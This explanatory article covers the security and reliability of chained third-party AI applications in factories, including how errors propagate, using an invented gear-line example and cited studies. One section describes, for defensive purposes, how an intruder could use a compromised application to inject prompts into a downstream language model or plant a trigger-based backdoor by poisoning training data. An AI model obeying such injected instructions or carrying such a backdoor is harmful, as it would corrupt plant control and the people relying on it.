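# Securing third-party AI applications in industrial automation

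## AI applications in the factory and how they are chained

Industrial automation uses machinery and computers to run production with little manual work. Engineers call the hardware and software that monitor and control the physical equipment operational technology (OT), as distinct from the information technology (IT) used in offices. Manufacturers increasingly add artificial intelligence (AI) to their OT, mostly as models trained on past data to sort images, forecast wear or recommend a setting.

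Such a model usually comes as part of an AI application, a software package that contains the trained model, the code that runs it and its settings. The plant owner, meaning the manufacturer that operates the plant and bears the consequences of a failure, may buy one application from a camera specialist and another from a furnace specialist, then pay an integrator to connect them. Applications form a chain when one uses the output of another. If an application in the chain can change a machine setting, product quality depends on software from several companies, and quite possibly none of them has seen the whole chain. To secure the chain, the owner needs to keep intruders out and also needs grounds for believing that each application does its job, both on its own and when connected to the others.

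### From sensor to business software

Ordinary control of a furnace needs no AI. A sensor measures the temperature. A controller, the industrial computer that directly drives machines (often a programmable logic controller, or PLC), compares the reading with a setpoint, or target value, and opens or closes the gas valve to reduce the difference. It repeats this loop for years, and the engineer who programmed it can work out beforehand what it will do for any reading.

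Operators monitor the controllers through a supervisory system, which displays their readings and lets operators intervene. Site-wide software forms the next layer, where a manufacturing execution system tracks each order through the plant and a historian stores the measurements. At the top, business software handles purchasing, planning and accounts. Engineers commonly number these layers from 0 to 5, using a scheme called the Purdue Model.

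*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), lists established and potential uses of AI at each level.

| Level | What sits there | Example AI uses |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Supplying data for training models and for spotting deviations |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs and similar devices | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or help hold a known safe state |
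| 2: local supervision | Supervisory systems and operator screens | Detecting early signs of equipment trouble and alerting operators |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Manufacturing execution systems, historians | Predicting maintenance needs; recommending actions to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Corporate IT | Improving workflows; analysing OT and IT data together, for instance to detect threats |

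Most models at levels 0 to 3 are predictive. Large language models, which generate text in reply to a written prompt, are mostly used at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. At levels 2 and 3, a model usually raises an alert or makes a recommendation, and an operator decides what to do. If a chain of applications ends in an automatic setpoint change, the operator no longer makes that decision.

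CISA wrote the document with eight other agencies and published it on 3 December 2025. Its partners were the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the national cybersecurity authorities of Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They address owners and operators of critical infrastructure, and they cover machine learning, large language models and AI agents (software that takes actions on its own), though they add that readers may apply the advice to older statistical and rule-based automation too. Four principles organise it:

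1. Understand AI, including its particular risks, how developers build it securely and what staff need to learn about it.
2. Consider whether AI suits the intended OT use at all, and manage the data, the vendors and the integration that come with it.
3. Establish governance and assurance, which includes testing models continually and fitting AI into existing security frameworks.
4. Build in oversight and failsafe mechanisms, and include AI in plans for responding to incidents.

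The principles are voluntary; the agencies only "encourage" owners and operators to act on them. Many factories also fall outside the document's intended readership. It is still relevant to them because a gear plant runs the same kinds of controllers and models as a waterworks, and because it is the closest these governments have come to a common position on AI in OT.

### A line that hardens gears

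In this invented example, a factory line heat-treats 10,000 gears a day. A furnace heats the steel, and an oil bath then cools it quickly to harden it. More gears crack in the oil if the furnace runs too hot, and if it runs too cool, the gears come out soft but look the same as good ones.

Application A, from supplier A, photographs every gear after cooling and picks out the cracked ones. It also reports a defect rate, where each percentage point represents 100 gears a day. Application B, from supplier B, reads that rate, lowers the furnace setpoint when cracks become more common, and raises it when they become rare. Application C, from supplier C, uses the furnace settings and the expected number of good gears to schedule the coming batches and order steel. The suppliers and numbers are invented, but each task is fairly ordinary.

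The chain spans several levels of the plant, starting with the camera at level 0. A and B run on an edge device, an industrial computer near the machines, and B sends its output to the furnace controller at level 1. C works with site-wide data at level 3, and its orders reach the purchasing software at level 4. Operators can see the defect rate and the setpoint on their screens, but nobody has to approve a change.

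Supplier A built its application to sort gears. In that job, a false alarm wastes one good gear, and a buyer might accept a fair number of false alarms in exchange for missing fewer cracks. Once the integrator feeds the defect rate to application B, the same false alarms also help set the temperature of a furnace, even though application A has not changed.

### What is in the package, and how it reaches the machine

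Siemens' *AI Suite on Industrial Edge* describes one complete route for an AI model from a data scientist's computer to a production line. Siemens (2026) announced the suite's general availability at that year's Hannover Messe, an industrial trade fair. The customer or a supplier provides the trained model.

The developer first packages the model. With the AI SDK, a Python library, the developer defines the model's inputs and outputs, specifies what it needs to run, and bundles it with the surrounding code into a file that works without an outside connection. Microsoft documents a version of this process that starts in its own cloud and includes preprocessing and post-processing logic in the bundle. In application A, preprocessing might crop the photograph and even out the lighting. The model then scores each gear for how likely it is to be cracked, and post-processing counts every score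 above a threshold as a defect. Lowering the threshold raises the defect rate even when the model and the gears stay the same, so changing one line in a settings file can change how the furnace runs.

A buyer usually cannot inspect the trained model inside the package, called the embedded model, which Supplier A may have obtained from another company. Siemens' *Packaging ML models for deployment on the AI Inference Server* describes how the developer wraps the model in a pipeline configuration package, then converts this into an edge configuration package for the device. The pipeline may have one component or several. Siemens provides two tools for finding packaging errors before conversion. A validator confirms that the required Python packages are available, and a runner simulates the pipeline on the developer's own computer. Passing the validator does not show that the model can tell a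 crack from a scratch, which the developer has to test separately.

The AI Asset Manager, a factory-level program, fetches finished packages, installs them on the chosen edge devices, tracks versions and collects data on model performance. It can also roll out a new version in stages or restore an old one. Siemens gives the example of fifty inspection stations at three sites, where an update without such a tool would take fifty manual operations. The tool can install a faulty model on all fifty stations just as easily, but a staged rollout limits this risk. A separate system, Industrial Edge Management, manages the devices' firmware, health and other applications.

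The model finally runs on the AI Inference Server, a program on the edge device. Siemens' *Automating industrial AI model deployment*, a 2024 blog post that uses older names for some of the components, explains why developers train models in the cloud but run them on the edge device. The cloud offers large datasets and training hardware, but sending it all the data from a shop floor can cost too much, and waiting for the answer can take too long. A camera station, for example, has to pass or reject a part before the next one arrives.

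Connectors link the edge device to the plant. They handle the common industrial protocols, so an application can exchange data with controllers, drives and robots from different manufacturers. A separate connector brings in camera images. Applications pass results to each other over what Siemens calls the Databus, which uses the publish-and-subscribe protocol MQTT. One application publishes a message under a topic, and every application that subscribes to the topic receives it. The publisher does not need a list of subscribers. This is convenient for an integrator, who can connect B to A's defect rate by adding a subscription, without changing A. It also means that supplier A may never learn that a furnace depends on its crack counts.

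In Siemens's example of an electronics line, the model labels circuit boards as pass or fail, and the results go to a quality management system or an operator's dashboard. Images and results also go back to the data scientists, who retrain the model and send out a new version by the same route. The gear line adds one subscriber that adjusts a furnace, and retraining will change the model that feeds that subscriber from time to time.

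### App stores and the Margo specification

Automation companies now run app stores for their edge devices. Customers of Emerson's PACEdge platform can browse a single repository and install containerised applications (programs bundled with everything they need to run), including AI-based analytics and vision systems, according to Processing Magazine's *Emerson launches PACEdge 3.0* (2026). In 2026, Siemens's Industrial Edge Marketplace began offering HighByte's Intelligence Hub, a third-party tool for combining and transforming plant data. Evertiq's *Siemens, HighByte partner on industrial data operations* (2026) reports the companies' claim that a Brazilian glassmaker, Vivix Vidros Planos, digitalised its core production process with 30 industrial applications. The companies do not specify how many of the 30 contain AI or read one another's output, but the number gives an idea of how much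 software one production process can depend on. How far a store listing counts as evidence that an application is secure depends on the terms the store's operator sets for sellers.

Each store serves its own platform, which is awkward for a plant with devices from several makers. The Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, launched an initiative called Margo in April 2024 to deal with this. The founding members were ABB, Rockwell Automation, Schneider Electric, Siemens, Microsoft and Capgemini, and about 40 vendors had joined by early 2026. Margo concentrates on orchestration, meaning the installation, updating and supervision of applications across many edge devices. Its chair, Bart Nieuwborg of Rockwell, told Gillhuber (2025), in *checked up on!*, that the project does not try to solve every interoperability problem.

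Most of the effort falls on vendors. In TFiR's *How Margo Is Breaking Vendor Lock-In for Industrial Edge Computing*, Nieuwborg explains that an application developer has to describe in a standard form what the application does and what it requires of a device. The device maker describes what the device offers. The maker of the fleet manager, the tool a plant uses to control all its devices, builds in Margo's interfaces so that the tool can match applications to devices and install the software.

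Linux Foundation's *Margo Initiative Accelerates Interoperable Edge Application Management with Preview Release 1* (2026) announced Margo's first public version on 13 January 2026. It consists of an early specification and a sandbox of working open-source programs on which vendors can try it out. A user can register a device, install or remove an application and watch how it runs. According to Margo's *PR1 FAQ*, the preview has no device management, no enforcement of policies on the device and no conformance testing. TFiR's article counts conformance toolkits among the contents of the preview, but the project's own list, which is the better authority, places them in the first general release, planned for 2026. According to fnocerino's *Plugfest#2 Recap Blog* (2026), Margo's members were still working on a second preview in July, which they tested across products from several vendors at a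 four-day meeting in Nuremberg. No general release seems to have followed so far.

The most important gap for a chain is data exchange between applications. Hilscher (2026), a maker of industrial communication technology that joined Margo in April, states that the first revision of the specification will not address it but that the project intends to do so later. i3X, a separate American effort, comes closer to filling this gap with a common interface through which applications find and read manufacturing data. CESMII (2026), a non-profit institute for smart manufacturing, released a beta version of i3X in April and expected to complete version 1.0 in June.

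If both standards succeed, the owner of the gear line could install A and B on any conforming device, and B could find A's defect rate without custom programming. But neither standard would define how that rate is calculated. Supplier A might count defects over the last hundred gears, while supplier B assumed a whole shift. A might also include gears that a worker later cleared by hand. B would still receive a well-formed percentage and adjust the furnace accordingly. Currently, the integrator has to compare the two definitions.

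### What buyers expect, and what AI changes

The four terms for what the plant owner wants from these applications are easily confused. Security, as CISA and its partners define it, concerns the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and of the systems that hold it. An intruder who swaps the model inside application A for a doctored one has breached security. Functional safety concerns physical harm to people or property, and the agencies use "safety" on its own to mean only this. Many engineers use "functional safety" more narrowly, for protective functions such as the cut-off that stops the gas when a furnace overheats.

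Reliability means that an application does its job, under the stated conditions, for as long as the owner needs it. If a film of oil on the lens causes A to count cracks that are not there, A is unreliable, even though nobody has broken in or been hurt. Assurance is the justification for relying on an application for a stated use. Unlike the other properties, it depends on the evidence about the machine rather than on the machine itself, so an application can run well for years without assurance if nobody has checked it.

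Buyers of industrial equipment expect high reliability, and *Navigating Ethical AI Challenges in the Industrial Sector* (Tan and Hoffmann, 2026) explains why. Tan and Hoffmann are researchers at the automation company ABB, but they write from their own experience, not on its behalf, and offer no survey to support their description of customers. They write that industrial hardware runs for 10 to 40 years and that customers expect software and AI to last about as long. Customers and vendors build relationships over decades, and the systems they trade in are deterministic, meaning the same input always produces the same output. AI brings variable output, uncertain behaviour over its lifetime and, in some cases, variable running costs. Operators and maintenance technicians, who know their machines but not machine learning, will switch a system off the first time it produces a false result that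 they cannot explain.

"Variable output" can mean several different things. Developers of large language models usually build in some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. A crack detector normally has none, so the same photograph gets the same score as long as nobody alters the model. Its results vary because no two photographs are quite alike and because the supplier retrains it. They can also get worse after installation because conditions no longer match the training data, which is called drift. A new steel grade with a duller surface might be enough to cause it. A buyer who asks only whether the software is deterministic could get an honest yes from supplier A and still have problems with varying photographs, retraining and drift.

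Tan and Hoffmann also point out that the correctness of predictive maintenance or control is hard to demonstrate, because if the system works the fault never happens, and nobody can be sure that it would have happened otherwise. If application B lowers the setpoint and few gears crack in the following week, the owner cannot tell whether B prevented the cracks or the steel was good. Experience from other plants does not transfer easily either, since plants adapt even machines of the same type to their own purposes, and data from one may not fit another. Certification might have helped, but the schemes proposed so far have not caught on in industry. Tan and Hoffmann attribute this mainly to the paperwork, and partly to new European legislation that covers some of the same ground.

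Two of the requirements they list for industrial AI apply to chains. The first, which they call the "stacking of AI decisions", is that an AI system forms part of larger OT and IT systems, which may contain AI features of their own. The second is that an AI system should have influence only within the scope it has been tested for. They give each a single line and do not connect them, but satisfying both together is harder than satisfying either alone. For example, supplier A can show that its application sorts gears well, and supplier B can show that its application runs a furnace well at the defect rates from B's own trials. Both applications stay within their tested scope, but nobody has tested B's application at the defect rates that A's produces.

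## How a failure in one application reaches the others

The defect rate that application A reports can change when the gears have not, and B will still adjust the furnace. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation*, distinguish two kinds of error. A primary error occurs despite correct input, as when A mistakes a scratch for a crack. A propagated error results from an earlier application's wrong output, as when B cools the furnace because A has counted too many cracks. B may be working as its supplier intended. Its log will record the lower setpoint but not that the mistake began at the camera, so an engineer who looks only at B could spend days on the wrong machine.

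A failure can spread from one application to another in five ways. An application can deliver a wrong value that looks right, deliver a value late or not at all, or change what the value means. A wrong action can alter the plant, which changes the next input to other applications. An intruder who controls one application can use it to attack the others.

### A wrong output that looks right

On an ordinary day on the invented gear line, 100 of the 10,000 gears have cracks. Application A finds 95% of them and raises a false alarm on 2% of the 9,900 sound gears, so it flags 293 gears, of which 198, about two thirds, are sound. Such a high share of false alarms is common when defects are rare, and the integrator has set up B to treat a flag rate of 2.93% as normal. Then a film of oil forms on the lens, and A raises false alarms on 5% of sound gears.

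| Invented figures, per day | False alarms at 2% | False alarms at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Cracked gears flagged | 95 | 95 |
| Sound gears flagged | 198 | 495 |
| All gears flagged | 293 | 590 |
| Defect rate that B receives | 2.93% | 5.90% |
| Gears that really have cracks | 1% | 1% |

The defect rate that B receives doubles. This is plausible, since a bad delivery of steel could have the same effect, and B has no other data on cracks, so it lowers the setpoint of a furnace that was working well. Some gears now come out soft, and A passes them because soft gears look the same as hard ones.

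Application C calculates the day's good output by counting the gears that A has not flagged, and this count falls from 9,707 to 9,410. To get back to 9,707 at the new rate, the plant would have to start about 10,316 gears a day, so C schedules extra batches and orders steel for 316 more gears a day. The plant does not need this steel, since 495 of the rejected gears are sound. C also counts the soft gears as good, so its stock figures leave out sound gears and include soft ones. A worker can wipe the lens in a minute, but by the time someone does, the soft gears may have left the plant and the steel may be on its way.

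*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for companies whose AI agents work together, describes the same pattern among agents, which it calls a "cascading reliability failure." It begins when one agent accepts another's wrong output as valid input. The error then spreads unnoticed, and its consequences often become broader at each step. On the gear line, a dirty lens leads to a wrong temperature and then to a purchase.

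Chip makers have worked for more than a decade on a link much like the one between A and B. Measuring every silicon wafer is slow and expensive, so some plants use virtual metrology, in which a model predicts the measurement from machine data. A run-to-run controller then uses the prediction to adjust the machine before the next batch. Kao, Cheng and colleagues (2013) warned that acting on an unreliable prediction may be worse than having none, and they proposed giving the controller a "reliance index" that measures how reliable each prediction is. *Gaussian Process Regression for Virtual Metrology-enabled Run-to-Run Control in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Wan and McLoone, 2017) likewise gives the controller both the prediction and a measure of confidence in it. Application A sends B only a percentage, with no measure of confidence, so B responds to a doubtful 5.9% as strongly as to a certain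 one.

Average accuracy is also a poor guide to the errors one application will pass to the next. *A Certifiable Machine Learning-Based Pipeline to Predict Fatigue Life of Aircraft Structures* (2025) describes a chain in which models predict the stresses on an aircraft and later models use those stresses to predict fatigue damage. Small errors in the stresses carry over into the damage predictions. The damage models' mean relative error is well above the median because a few predictions are far off. Most of these outliers are for parts with little damage, where errors matter less. A buyer who knows only the average cannot tell whether the large errors fall where they are harmless or where the next application is most sensitive to them.

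### Outputs that arrive late or not at all

If A crashes, it stops publishing its defect rate, and B receives nothing. What B does next depends on a few lines of code that supplier B may have written without considering A. B could hold the furnace at its current setpoint, which is probably harmless for a while. It could keep using the last rate it received and, if that rate was high, keep lowering the temperature based on one old number. The worst choice would be to treat the missing value as zero. B would then act as if no gears were cracking and raise the temperature until many did, while the camera that should count them was down.

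A correct value can still cause trouble if it arrives late. Suppose gears take an hour to get from the furnace to the camera, and B lowers the setpoint by 2 degrees every ten minutes while the defect rate is high. B will have lowered it by 12 degrees before A photographs the first gear from the cooler furnace. If 4 degrees would have been enough, the furnace is now 8 degrees too cool, and the same delay applies when B raises the setpoint again. The temperature can swing back and forth like this for a long time, even though neither application has a fault.

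Control engineers are familiar with the problem of late measurements. *Stability analysis of semiconductor manufacturing process with EWMA run-to-run controllers* (2015) concerns controllers that average past measurements and give recent ones more weight. It lists several earlier studies of how measurement delay affects the stability of such a process. Nearly all assume a fixed delay, and only one allows the delay to vary at random. The delay in a chain of applications is likely to vary, because applications on the same edge device compete for processing time and a network can hold up messages. Supplier A's accuracy tests would not reveal the delay or its effect on stability, because a late crack count can still be correct.

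### A change in what a value means

Supplier A might start reporting the defect rate as a fraction, so that 2.93 becomes 0.0293. If B still expects a percentage, it treats this as a defect rate near zero and raises the furnace temperature. A hundredfold drop is easy to notice, but a smaller change in meaning is harder to spot. For example, supplier A might retrain its model to count deep scratches as defects because another customer asked for it. The rate might then rise from 2.93% to 4%, and B would cool the furnace even though the scratches come from a conveyor.

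Scores cause a similar problem. Application A might publish a score for how likely each gear is to be cracked, and the integrator might set B to ignore scores below 0.8. A retrained model may sort the gears as well as the old one but give most of them slightly higher scores. More gears then reach 0.8 and B responds to more of them, even though A's own pass and fail decisions stay the same because its settings file has a new threshold.

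These failures are hard to classify as either primary or propagated errors. Application A's output is correct by its supplier's definition, and application B handles it as B's supplier intended. The mistake is in the connection between them, which the integrator made, perhaps two years earlier, from a description that was accurate at the time.

### Loops that feed a mistake back

The gear line is a loop as well as a chain. B changes the furnace, which affects the gears, and A photographs the gears and sends B a new crack rate. The loop helps when the furnace really is too hot, because cooling it reduces the cracks and the rate returns to normal.

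With oil on the lens, the reported defect rate cannot return to normal. Suppose B keeps lowering the setpoint until the rate is back at 2.93%. Even if cooling prevented every crack, A would still raise false alarms on 5% of 10,000 sound gears and B would receive a rate of 5.0%, so B would keep cooling the furnace until it reached some limit. If the cooler furnace halved the number of cracked gears to 50, the reported rate would fall from 5.90% to 5.45%, and operators who saw the temperature and the defect rate fall together on their screens could easily conclude that the furnace had been the problem.

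*Physics-Grounded Multi-Agent Architecture for Traceable, Risk-Aware Human-AI Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) describes MAKA, a system that advises engineers on machining and has a safeguard against excessive correction. MAKA examines how measured errors change over time. If the smallest and largest errors stay close together, the drift is consistent and a correction makes sense. If they spread apart, the process is no longer stable and MAKA doesn't correct it. This protects against reacting to noise, but the oil film would probably pass the test because it raises the rate steadily, and a constant sensor bias looks the same as a constant furnace fault.

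The failure can also spread more slowly, through retraining. Supplier A's data scientists may use pictures from the line to train the next version of the model. If they label the pictures with the application's verdicts and no person checks them, the 495 sound gears a day enter the training data as cracked. The new model could then learn to reject gears with an oily sheen, and wiping the lens would no longer fix the problem.

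AI systems that protect the same installation can also amplify a disturbance when each reacts to the other's action, according to *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge", 2026), a review of research on advanced AI in critical infrastructure. On the gear line, this could happen if another supplier's energy-saving application raised or lowered the furnace load whenever B changed the setpoint.

### One application attacking its neighbours

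An intruder who takes over A can manipulate B by publishing a false defect rate, without breaking into B. B will accept the rate because it comes from the usual source in the usual form. A high rate leads to soft gears. A rate near zero makes B heat the furnace until gears crack, and A, under the intruder's control, does not report the cracks.

The intruder can also use A's position on the edge device and its network. If the message bus lets any application publish to any topic, the intruder can use A to send values in the name of other applications. The intruder can also flood the bus so that genuine messages arrive late, or send B a malformed message that exploits a fault in B's code. The intruder may find passwords that another application has stored on the same device. If C contains a language model that reads free text, such as a comment field in A's reports, the intruder can insert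 instructions there that the model may follow, an attack called prompt injection.

The attack may start long before delivery. As *SoK* explains, someone who can tamper with training data can plant a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when a particular trigger appears. The model passes its tests as long as the test data do not contain the trigger. For A, the trigger might be a certain mark on the tray that carries the gears. The same review describes a longer, hypothetical but plausible sequence on a power grid, in which a poisoned demand forecast leads to wrong dispatch decisions, protective relays trip, and several systems lose power.

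### How error rates build up

A simple formula shows how much the later applications depend on the earlier ones. Let e(k) be the share of wrong outputs at stage k of a chain. The application at stage k receives correct input in a share 1 − e(k−1) of cases and gets a fraction *a* of them wrong. In the other cases its input is already wrong, and it gets a fraction *b* of those wrong. Together:

**e(k) = a(1 − e(k−1)) + b·e(k−1)**

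The first term counts primary errors. The second consists almost entirely of propagated errors if *b* is much larger than *a*.

Suppose the first application is wrong 2% of the time, and each later one is wrong 1% of the time when the application before it is right (*a*) and 80% of the time when the application before it is wrong (*b*). The second application's error rate is 0.01 × 0.98 + 0.80 × 0.02, or 2.58%, and the third's is 3.04%. In a longer chain, the rate would approach a/(1 + a − b), which is about 4.8%. If *b* is only 10%, the second application is wrong 1.18% of the time and the third 1.11%. The later applications are then more accurate than the first, because they are usually right even when the application before them is wrong.

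Using better models reduces the error rate in this chain less than lowering *b* does. Halving *a* to 0.5% while *b* stays at 80% leaves the third application with an error rate of 2.16%, almost twice the rate after cutting *b* to 10%. The usual way to lower *b* is to add output checks, which are fixed rules that accept, limit or reject an application's output before anything acts on it.

Engineers often use an even simpler calculation, which multiplies the accuracies of the individual applications. If each of four applications is right 99% of the time, this gives 0.99^4, or 96.1%, for the whole chain. The calculation assumes that every application keeps its 99% accuracy on correct input once it is part of the chain, and that a wrong input always produces a wrong output. The second assumption sets *b* to 100%, where the formula above gives the same answer. If *b* is lower, this assumption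 understates how often the final output is right. When the first application is wrong 1% of the time and *a* is 1% for the others, the fourth output is right 97.1% of the time with *b* at 80%, and 98.9% with *b* at 10%.

The first assumption is more dangerous because the 99% usually comes from the supplier's own test data. If each application is right only 97% of the time at the plant, the product of their accuracies falls to 88.5%. An average also doesn't show when the errors happen. A chain that gets four gears in every hundred wrong and one that gets everything wrong one day in 26 are both right about 96% of the time. A dirty lens or a bad update causes the day-long failure, and nearly every later output that day will be based on bad input.

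Neither calculation accounts for the furnace loop, where the last action changes the first input, or for the difference in severity between a wrongly rejected gear and a wrong setpoint. They also do not cover attacks, because *a* and *b* are averages over ordinary cases and an intruder will look for the inputs that B gets wrong every time.

Few developers have measured anything like *a* and *b*. One example from far outside manufacturing is *CoCoReviewBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that review scientific papers. It compared the errors of a later step when the earlier output was clean and when it was faulty. Faulty inputs did lead to errors, but they accounted for only 15.73% of the later errors, measured by word count, on one path and 3.17% on another, because the earlier steps were fairly accurate and seldom passed on bad input. In the invented chain, wrong inputs account for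 about 17% of the second application's errors when *b* is 10%, and 62% when *b* is 80%.

The benchmark paper cautions that errors clustered in a few difficult papers, so part of what looks like propagation may come from papers that are hard at every step. The same could happen on the gear line if an odd batch of steel confused A's model and also made the furnace respond unusually to B. An owner who only observes the line would then estimate *b* too high. Deliberately feeding B a wrong rate, while the steel and everything else stay normal, gives a better estimate.

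### Errors with a common cause

Two applications can fail together without exchanging messages. They may contain the same faulty software library, run on the same overheating edge device, or use the same underlying model. In the last case, *SoK* points out that someone who compromises the model upstream reaches every product built on it at once. Checking the messages between the applications does not help with such shared faults.

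Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, measured how often models go wrong on the same cases. They work for the reinsurer Munich Re and the equipment insurer Hartford Steam Boiler, which have an interest in whether many customers will claim at once. They trained different types of model on the same data. On Californian house prices, the errors of every pair of models were positively correlated, and some pairs exceeded 0.7, a common threshold for a strong correlation. On small photographs of everyday objects, similar types of model made similar errors, but the errors of quite different types were often only weakly correlated. When they fine-tuned eight large language models on financial news, the correlations were more widespread, perhaps because all eight have similar designs.

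They also trained eight versions of one model on the house prices, leaving out a different variable each time. The versions' errors remained moderately to strongly correlated, especially when the versions shared the most useful variables. Two suppliers who use the same public data with small changes may therefore sell applications that make much the same errors.

Their test of shared foundation models (large general models that developers adapt to particular tasks) is weaker evidence about factories. Li and colleagues adapted several image models to four different tasks and found that a model with many errors on one task tended to have many on the others. This shows that a poor foundation weakens everything built on it, but not that two applications with the same foundation will fail at the same moment. The researchers also gave each model only 2,000 training pictures and did not try to make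 the models accurate, so the correlations may differ in a finished product.

Shared causes matter most when the owner uses one application to check another. Suppose the gear line gets a second crack detector, and each detector misses 5 of the 100 cracked gears a day. If their errors are independent, both miss the same gear about once in four days. If their errors have a correlation of 0.7, both miss the same 3.6 gears a day on average, about fourteen times as many, and the second detector catches only 1.4 of the 5 that the first misses. If their errors are identical, the second detector catches none of them.

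In a chain without such cross-checks, the overall success rate can be higher when the applications fail on the same parts. If four applications all fail on the same 1% of gears, the other 99% are processed without any error, compared with 96.1% if each fails on 1% independently. So a good overall success rate is no evidence that one application would catch another's mistakes.

### Two experiments with injected errors

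Pan and colleagues studied how failures spread between modules in a simulated self-driving car. One module detects objects in camera images, another detects them in laser scanner data, and a third combines the results to work out where the objects are. The modules exchange data by publishing messages to topics and subscribing to them, as applications do on Siemens' Databus. This let the researchers insert a program between two modules to intercept messages, add noise to images or remove some of the laser points, and pass the result on.

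The researchers based the frequency of the injected errors on published tests in bad weather. The camera module received no errors in clear weather, but the probability of an error was 40% in snow, 55% in rain and 60% in fog. For the laser module, the probability was 25% in snow, 50% in rain and 60% in fog. In four scenarios, the conditions lasted for the whole 200-second run. In three others, snow, rain or fog came and went, causing errors only between seconds 50 and 100 and between seconds 150 and 200. The simulation recorded errors 20 times a second, and the researchers ran each scenario 30 times.

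Their statistical model gives the rate at which a later module makes errors at time t:

**λ(t) = λ⁰ + Σ α·exp(−β(t − tⱼ))**

λ⁰ is the module's constant rate of primary errors. Every earlier error, at time tⱼ in a module one stage back, adds an amount α that fades at speed β. If α is zero, nothing propagates. If β is small, the effect lasts a long time. Since no error in the log carries a label, the method estimates from the timing how likely each one is to be primary or propagated.

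The researchers fitted this model to the first 180 seconds of each run and predicted the number of errors in the last 20. They compared it with three standard reliability models without propagation. All four predicted about equally well when the weather was constant. When it came and went, the model with propagation was clearly better, probably because the others can only fit a steady or slowly changing error rate. A plant could therefore use a standard model if its conditions stayed the same, but conditions in a factory change with every new batch of steel.

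The paper doesn't estimate α and β for the car, but it does for a separate test on artificial data, where the true values were known. In that test, the later module had a primary error rate of 0.5 per unit of time, and each error in either of two earlier modules caused an average of 0.3 further errors in it. About 19% of the later module's errors were therefore propagated. Using the full record, the method estimated the primary rate at 0.481 and propagation at about 0.295. To save computing time, the researchers also tried cutting the record into pieces and ignoring any effect that crossed from one piece to the next. With 500 very short pieces, the propagation estimate fell to 0.25 and the estimated primary rate rose to 0.533.

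A plant owner who examines the logs in short extracts will therefore miss slow effects and blame the later application for errors that began earlier. In the artificial data, an effect faded within a few units of time, so extracts of 50 units were long enough. On the gear line, though, hours may pass between a dirty lens and the first complaint about soft gears, and weeks may pass before the unneeded steel arrives.

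Inserting a program to corrupt messages in transit should work in a factory much as it did in the simulation. The numbers will not carry over, and two of the model's assumptions fit a factory badly. The model treats the primary error rate as constant because car makers test their modules strictly, but a crack detector's error rate can drift. It also lets old errors fade because a car constantly receives new images, but a gear that comes out soft stays soft, and a steel order stands until somebody cancels it. Pan and colleagues name industrial automation as future work.

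*OrchestraBench* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested large language models, which are less like most factory equipment but closer to what may run at the planning level. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, a chain of arithmetic steps, planted a single error near the beginning, and counted how many later stages went wrong. The error was either visible, such as a failed calculation tool, or hidden, such as a wrong intermediate value or two conflicting results.

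| Stages in the chain | Later stages corrupted on average, hidden or ambiguous errors | The same, failed tool |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.93 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.85 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.80 | 0 |
| 6 | 3.63 | 0 |
| 7 | 4.67 | 0 |

When the tool failed, the model did the sum itself and the chain recovered. The chain recovered from an ambiguous instruction about 30% of the time, but in the main experiment it never recovered from the three hidden kinds of error. Telling it to try again only reproduced the mistake and delayed its discovery. Chen and colleagues repeated the test with the same sums presented as a loan application. The model then recovered from only 70% of tool failures, and the hidden errors were just as harmful. Two other Claude models showed almost the same pattern.

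The steady growth in the table results partly from the experiment's design, as the researchers acknowledge. Each step of the arithmetic uses the previous answer, so a wrong number makes nearly everything after it wrong, and *b* is close to 100%. Applications on a production line can be less sensitive to errors. For example, B would hardly react if A reported 3.0% instead of 2.93%. The experiment also used a single model for every stage, rather than separate products from several suppliers, so its averages shouldn't be used to predict error rates in a factory.

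The difference between visible and hidden errors is more likely to hold there. A plant usually notices when a camera goes dark, but an incorrect reading of 5.9% looks like any other, and requesting it from A again returns the same figure. In a further test, the model recovered from 67% of the errors when the researchers gave it a trusted copy of the earlier value, and from 8% without the copy. B is like the model without the copy unless it gets independent evidence about the gears, such as a daily count by a person.

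### Cases from real factories

No public report so far seems to describe a factory failure that spread from one AI application to another. *SoK* also found only sparse evidence of failures spreading between systems in critical infrastructure. Of the 226 sources it analysed, only 23 dealt with such failures, while 157 dealt with the new abilities that AI gives attackers and defenders. It warns that these counts reflect what researchers have written about rather than how often such events occur.

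In a well-known recent case from manufacturing, Ford took on 350 veteran engineers, some of them former employees, after AI had failed to deliver the expected quality, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Rosenholtz in *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short*. Part of their job was to help reprogram the AI tools. Ford had also installed 900 cameras that use AI to find defects. In a statement to Rosenholtz's outlet, Ford described the 350 as promotions and new hires who work alongside newer staff, and called AI a powerful tool that is only as good as the people using it. Charles Poon, Ford's vice president for vehicle hardware engineering, told reporters that the company had given too little attention to its most experienced engineers, according to Fortune (2026). Those engineers now run weekly design reviews to find possible failures before a design reaches the factory.

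It is less clear whether AI caused any harm at Ford. *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers After AI Quality Control Failures Lead to Recalls* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, links the AI systems to 94 recalls. However, software wrote that summary, and the entry labels news articles inconsistently, some as reports of harm and others as background. The accounts describe a company that relied too much on its tools, and none mentions one AI application acting on another's output.

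Older records also lack an example of a failure spreading between applications. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 242* describes a robot that killed a worker at a car-parts factory in India after a sensor fault, but the incident involved one machine and no linked applications.

There may be few cases because few plants yet let a chain of AI applications change a setpoint without human approval. Such failures may also happen and go unrecognised. Incident databases depend largely on news reports, and journalists hear about injuries and recalls rather than a furnace that ran too cool for a week. Even the manufacturer may not trace the fault back to the camera, because an investigation into a batch of soft gears would probably start with the furnace and might well end there.

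## Deciding how much assurance each application needs

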